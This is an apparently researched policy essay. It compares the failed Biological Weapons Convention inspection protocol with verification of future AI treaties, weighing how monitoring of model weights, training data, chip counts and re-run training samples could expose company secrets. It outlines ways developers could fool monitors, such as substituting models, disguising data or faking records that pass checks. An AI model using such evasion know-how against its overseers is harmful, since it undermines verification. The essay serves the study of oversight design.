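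Still, the industry's objection probably wasn't decisive in July 2001. The United States had independent reasons to refuse, and its officials had called interference with export controls unacceptable well before the final text appeared. Mahley's refusal to consider even an amended text also suggests this. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for fewer visits or stronger rights for site managers, and the other states would have had good reason to agree.

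European policy also suggests that a large drug industry did not by itself lead a government to oppose visits. Several EU members had major drug companies, yet the Acronym Institute reports that in May 1999 the European Union formally declared randomly selected visits an essential part of an effective protocol. The United States disagreed. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States led the world in biotechnology and its companies may have had more secrets to lose. But the US government also had by far the largest biodefence programme to consider, and most European governments had no such concern.

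The industry probably had more influence earlier, when the United States was deciding what kind of visits to accept. The US delegation shared PhRMA's opposition to random visits and sought the ban on sampling, which removed one way of checking what a plant was growing. Measures that protected information about a company's products also limited what visitors could learn about a weapons programme, and so contributed to the weak detection that the United States later gave as a reason for rejecting the text. The industry was not solely responsible, since the Defense Department and several other governments wanted limits on access for their own purposes.

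### The talks since 2001

In late 2026 the BWC still has no inspection system. Its members set up the BWC Working Group to consider how to strengthen the treaty, including its verification, and gave it fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. They urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it works by consensus and missed that target. The proposals that came closest to adoption would create two mechanisms, one for international cooperation and assistance and one for reviewing developments in science and technology, but neither would send inspectors to a factory. According to CBW Events, which publishes reports on BWC meetings, a plan to adopt both at a special conference in 2025 gained substantial support, but Russia then put forward an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. Richard Guthrie, who writes those reports, says some delegations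 were still insisting in early 2026 that the two mechanisms have equal prominence. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it difficult to avoid the conclusion that the two decades since the protocol failed have been wasted.

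## What AI companies could lose to international monitors

Writers on AI treaties already cite the BWC case as a warning. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements and concludes that greater transparency makes verification more robust but could expose proprietary information or state secrets. Its example is the US rejection of the protocol. The paper's case study says the United States thought the protocol would not verify compliance well enough, but its list of lessons says the United States was worried about proprietary information. Both were among the reasons the United States gave in 2001, along with biodefence and export controls. The lesson alone might suggest that better protection of trade secrets would have saved the protocol, which is doubtful.

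Verification methods have had to avoid leaks that create serious security risks and, "to a lesser extent", leaks of trade secrets, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the AI industry's most sensitive information.

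### Model weights

A treaty might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, before releasing it widely. A monitor would need to know how the model performed and whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. The worst leak would be a copy of the weights. The closest pharmaceutical counterpart is a production strain, because a copy of either is in effect the product. But a rival that stole a strain would still have to work out the rest of the process, whereas it could run a stolen model as soon as it had suitable chips and software.

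A monitor can do much of this work without a copy of the model. It can send the model questions on the developer's premises and record the answers, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. This is similar to a visit without sampling.

The developer could cheat by answering with a different model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a partial remedy called FlashProve, which lets a developer commit to one model and then prove mathematically that each answer came from it. The proof belongs to a family of methods that can keep the weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, so a monitor could probably use it for a sample of answers but not for all of a model's use. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify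 limits on the pace of AI development. They would not reveal a stronger model that the developer had hidden from the monitor.

Some rules would require a monitor to know about every use of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this difficult. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. These measures would also protect the weights from thieves, so the company would share the monitor's interest in them.

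### Training data

A rule might restrict training on certain material, such as data about weapons. To check compliance, a monitor would have to know what data the developer trained the model on. That could expose the developer's data sources, its methods of filtering and combining the data, and private information about its users. A drug company's nearest equivalent to training data is its production records, like those that inspectors sampled in Australia's trial visit.

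A computer, rather than a person, could read the training data. The monitor and the developer would agree on a test, such as a search for listed material, and run it on a machine that outputs only the result. But a search finds only what its designers thought to look for, and a developer might disguise forbidden text. Stricter rules are also harder to verify. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for large-scale computing. They say these methods might verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a model's training data but not necessarily one covering all of it, since a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing.

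### Algorithmic secrets

A monitor might need to know a model's design and training settings to work out how much computing a training run took, or to check that the developer followed a required safety practice. Sharing these details could leak the developer's ideas. An AI researcher could probably learn as much from a brief description of a training run as an experienced visitor could from the layout of a drug plant.

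Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect from human inspectors than model weights or data. Taking weights requires copying a large file, but an inspector can remember an algorithmic idea. A confidentiality agreement may discourage the inspector from repeating it, though a breach would be hard to prove. The best protection is a check that doesn't require anyone to see the algorithms.

### Counting chips

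The simplest such check is a count of the developer's chips. As an illustration, suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations such as additions and multiplications. A developer declares 10,000 chips, each able to perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the most that the chips can do in that time is:

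10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Any training run that started and finished within those 90 days stayed under the cap, even if every chip ran at full speed throughout. The monitor has learned how many chips the company owns and how fast they are, but nothing about the model or how the company trained it.

With 20,000 chips the maximum rises to 1.6 × 10²⁶. The developer complied if the run used less than about 64 per cent of that capacity. It may well have done so, because chips in large training runs rarely work at full speed, but the monitor can't tell from the chip count alone. The monitor would also need records of how busy the chips were and what jobs they ran, which might reveal how efficiently the developer trains or roughly how large its model is. A chip count is enough for a company far below the cap, but a company near it has to disclose more and probably has more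 valuable methods to lose.

The calculation assumes the developer has no undeclared chips. The figure of 10¹⁵ must also be the top speed for every kind of operation the cap counts, since many chips work faster with less precise numbers. Still, the method lets inspectors calculate the maximum output of computing from its inputs, which Majak said they could not do for microbes.

### Re-running part of the training

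Where a count is not enough, a monitor could check the developer's records by repeating a sample of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters of chips that both sides can physically secure. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with the code and data it used since the last save. It gives the monitor a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that would no longer match if the developer altered the file.
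2. After the run, the monitor picks some of the intervals between saves at random.
3. The developer loads the files for those intervals into the sealed cluster, which checks them against the fingerprints.
4. Starting from the earlier set of weights, the cluster repeats the training and compares the result with the later set.
5. The cluster outputs whether the two match, whether the code and data passed the agreed tests, and how much computing the interval took. The files never leave it.
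6. The monitor adds up the declared computing and compares it with what the data centre could have done, using measurements such as its power consumption. A large gap would suggest that the chips also did undeclared work.

The monitor needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, and every falsified interval would fail the comparison, a random sample of 60 intervals would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one falsified interval.

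That second condition may not hold. A developer could create code or data designed to pass the comparison while concealing the training's real purpose, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. Chips also produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation in a different order, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which a dishonest developer could exploit. The last step relies on an estimate of how much work the chips should have done, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

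The sealed cluster creates a risk of its own because it holds weights, data and code in one place. A hidden flaw in its hardware could expose all of them, so each side would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research progresses substantially, and say that many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. In theory, a sealed cluster protects secrets much better than managed access, since no inspector sees the files. But companies had already used managed access in real chemical plants by 2000.

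The methods closest to being ready rely on people. Governments could protect whistleblowers, gather intelligence or interview a developer's staff. Interviews might expose inconsistencies in a cover story, as Mahley said questions during inspections could. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, low-tech methods will probably be critical if states need verification soon. But interviews also give inspectors access to the people who know the algorithmic secrets.

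### What AI companies have accepted

Most of the outside review that AI companies have accepted so far is domestic and voluntary. According to the accounting firm EY, several developers agreed in May 2026 to give the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a presidential order set up a voluntary framework for such reviews that June. Some US companies have also given a foreign government access. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute. But the institute belongs to a close ally and tested the model with the company's agreement.

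Anthropic has since given outsiders much more access. In October 2026 it announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to remove certain categories of information, including details of its model architectures.

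METR's first report of this kind, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November. METR gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

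This is nearly the reverse of PhRMA's position, since Anthropic has accepted a permanent presence without any accusation and protects its secrets mainly by controlling what the evaluators publish. That works as long as readers trust METR. Under a treaty, the readers would be other governments, and one that suspected a violation might not accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

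Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include such access. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law combining risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei treats coordination with China as a separate step, which the United States would pursue while keeping its export controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads the essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland acknowledges that Amodei does not say this, so the reading should not be taken as Anthropic's stated position.

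The White House accord of September 2026 needs the same care. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to companies as "police yourselves". That is a journalist's interpretation, while Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

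The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is international but leaves oversight to national authorities. In the text the Dutch government published, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agree to publish only the non-sensitive findings. The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı counted six governments and ten companies, and reported that others could still join. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further in September,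 calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

Companies have voiced concerns about trade secrets most directly in response to disclosure rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. When Google agreed in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for such models, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Google was objecting to disclosure, however, and a company might accept a confidential inspection that revealed much more information if only a few people saw it.

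None of these voluntary commitments requires a company to admit inspectors from an international body. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which campaigns for stronger oversight and is probably more willing to accept it than some of its competitors.

### Where the comparison with drug companies fails

The protocol would have covered so many sites that inspectors could have visited each one only rarely. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so monitors could stay at each one. As Wasil and colleagues note, inspectors did this at certain sites under START I, a treaty limiting US and Soviet nuclear weapons, which let each side keep watch around the clock. A permanent team would be harder to deceive than one that came for 48 hours, but it would also have far more chances to learn secrets. With so few companies, it would also be hard for monitors to publish a report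 without revealing which one it was about.

AI chips are also easier to count than microbes, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, usually for months. Monitors would therefore have a better chance of catching a violation in AI training than BWC visitors had of finding a weapons programme, which strengthens the case for accepting some risk to secrets. This advantage shrinks once a model has been trained, because running it for a few users takes far fewer chips. Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model might be dangerous even without large-scale use.

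The theft of a production strain would mainly cost its owner money. A thief who stole a model's weights could also remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. The weights of a powerful model may therefore be both confidential business information and national security information. Because the public has an interest in keeping them secret, AI companies have a stronger argument than PhRMA had. They can also cite security to withhold information whose value is mostly commercial. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions could be read as a commercial concern or a safety concern, since helping other developers move faster would hurt its business and might leave less time for safety work.

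Finally, the inspectors might work for the company's main rival. Drug companies worried that a visitor would pass secrets to a foreign competitor, but most countries had no drug industry able to use those secrets. An AI agreement would probably have to include the United States and China, which Wasil and colleagues call the world's two leading AI powers, and each would want to check the other. A company can sue a competitor that uses a stolen process, but it has little recourse against a foreign government's laboratory. Inspectors from third countries would reduce this risk if enough of them had the necessary expertise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that monitors would see less that is unrelated to AI.

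Even a company that favours oversight may find inspectors from a rival state hard to accept. Amodei supports coordination with China but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese inspector who left with an algorithmic secret could help China do that, so Anthropic's willingness to give METR an employee's access is weak evidence that it would give an international team the same.
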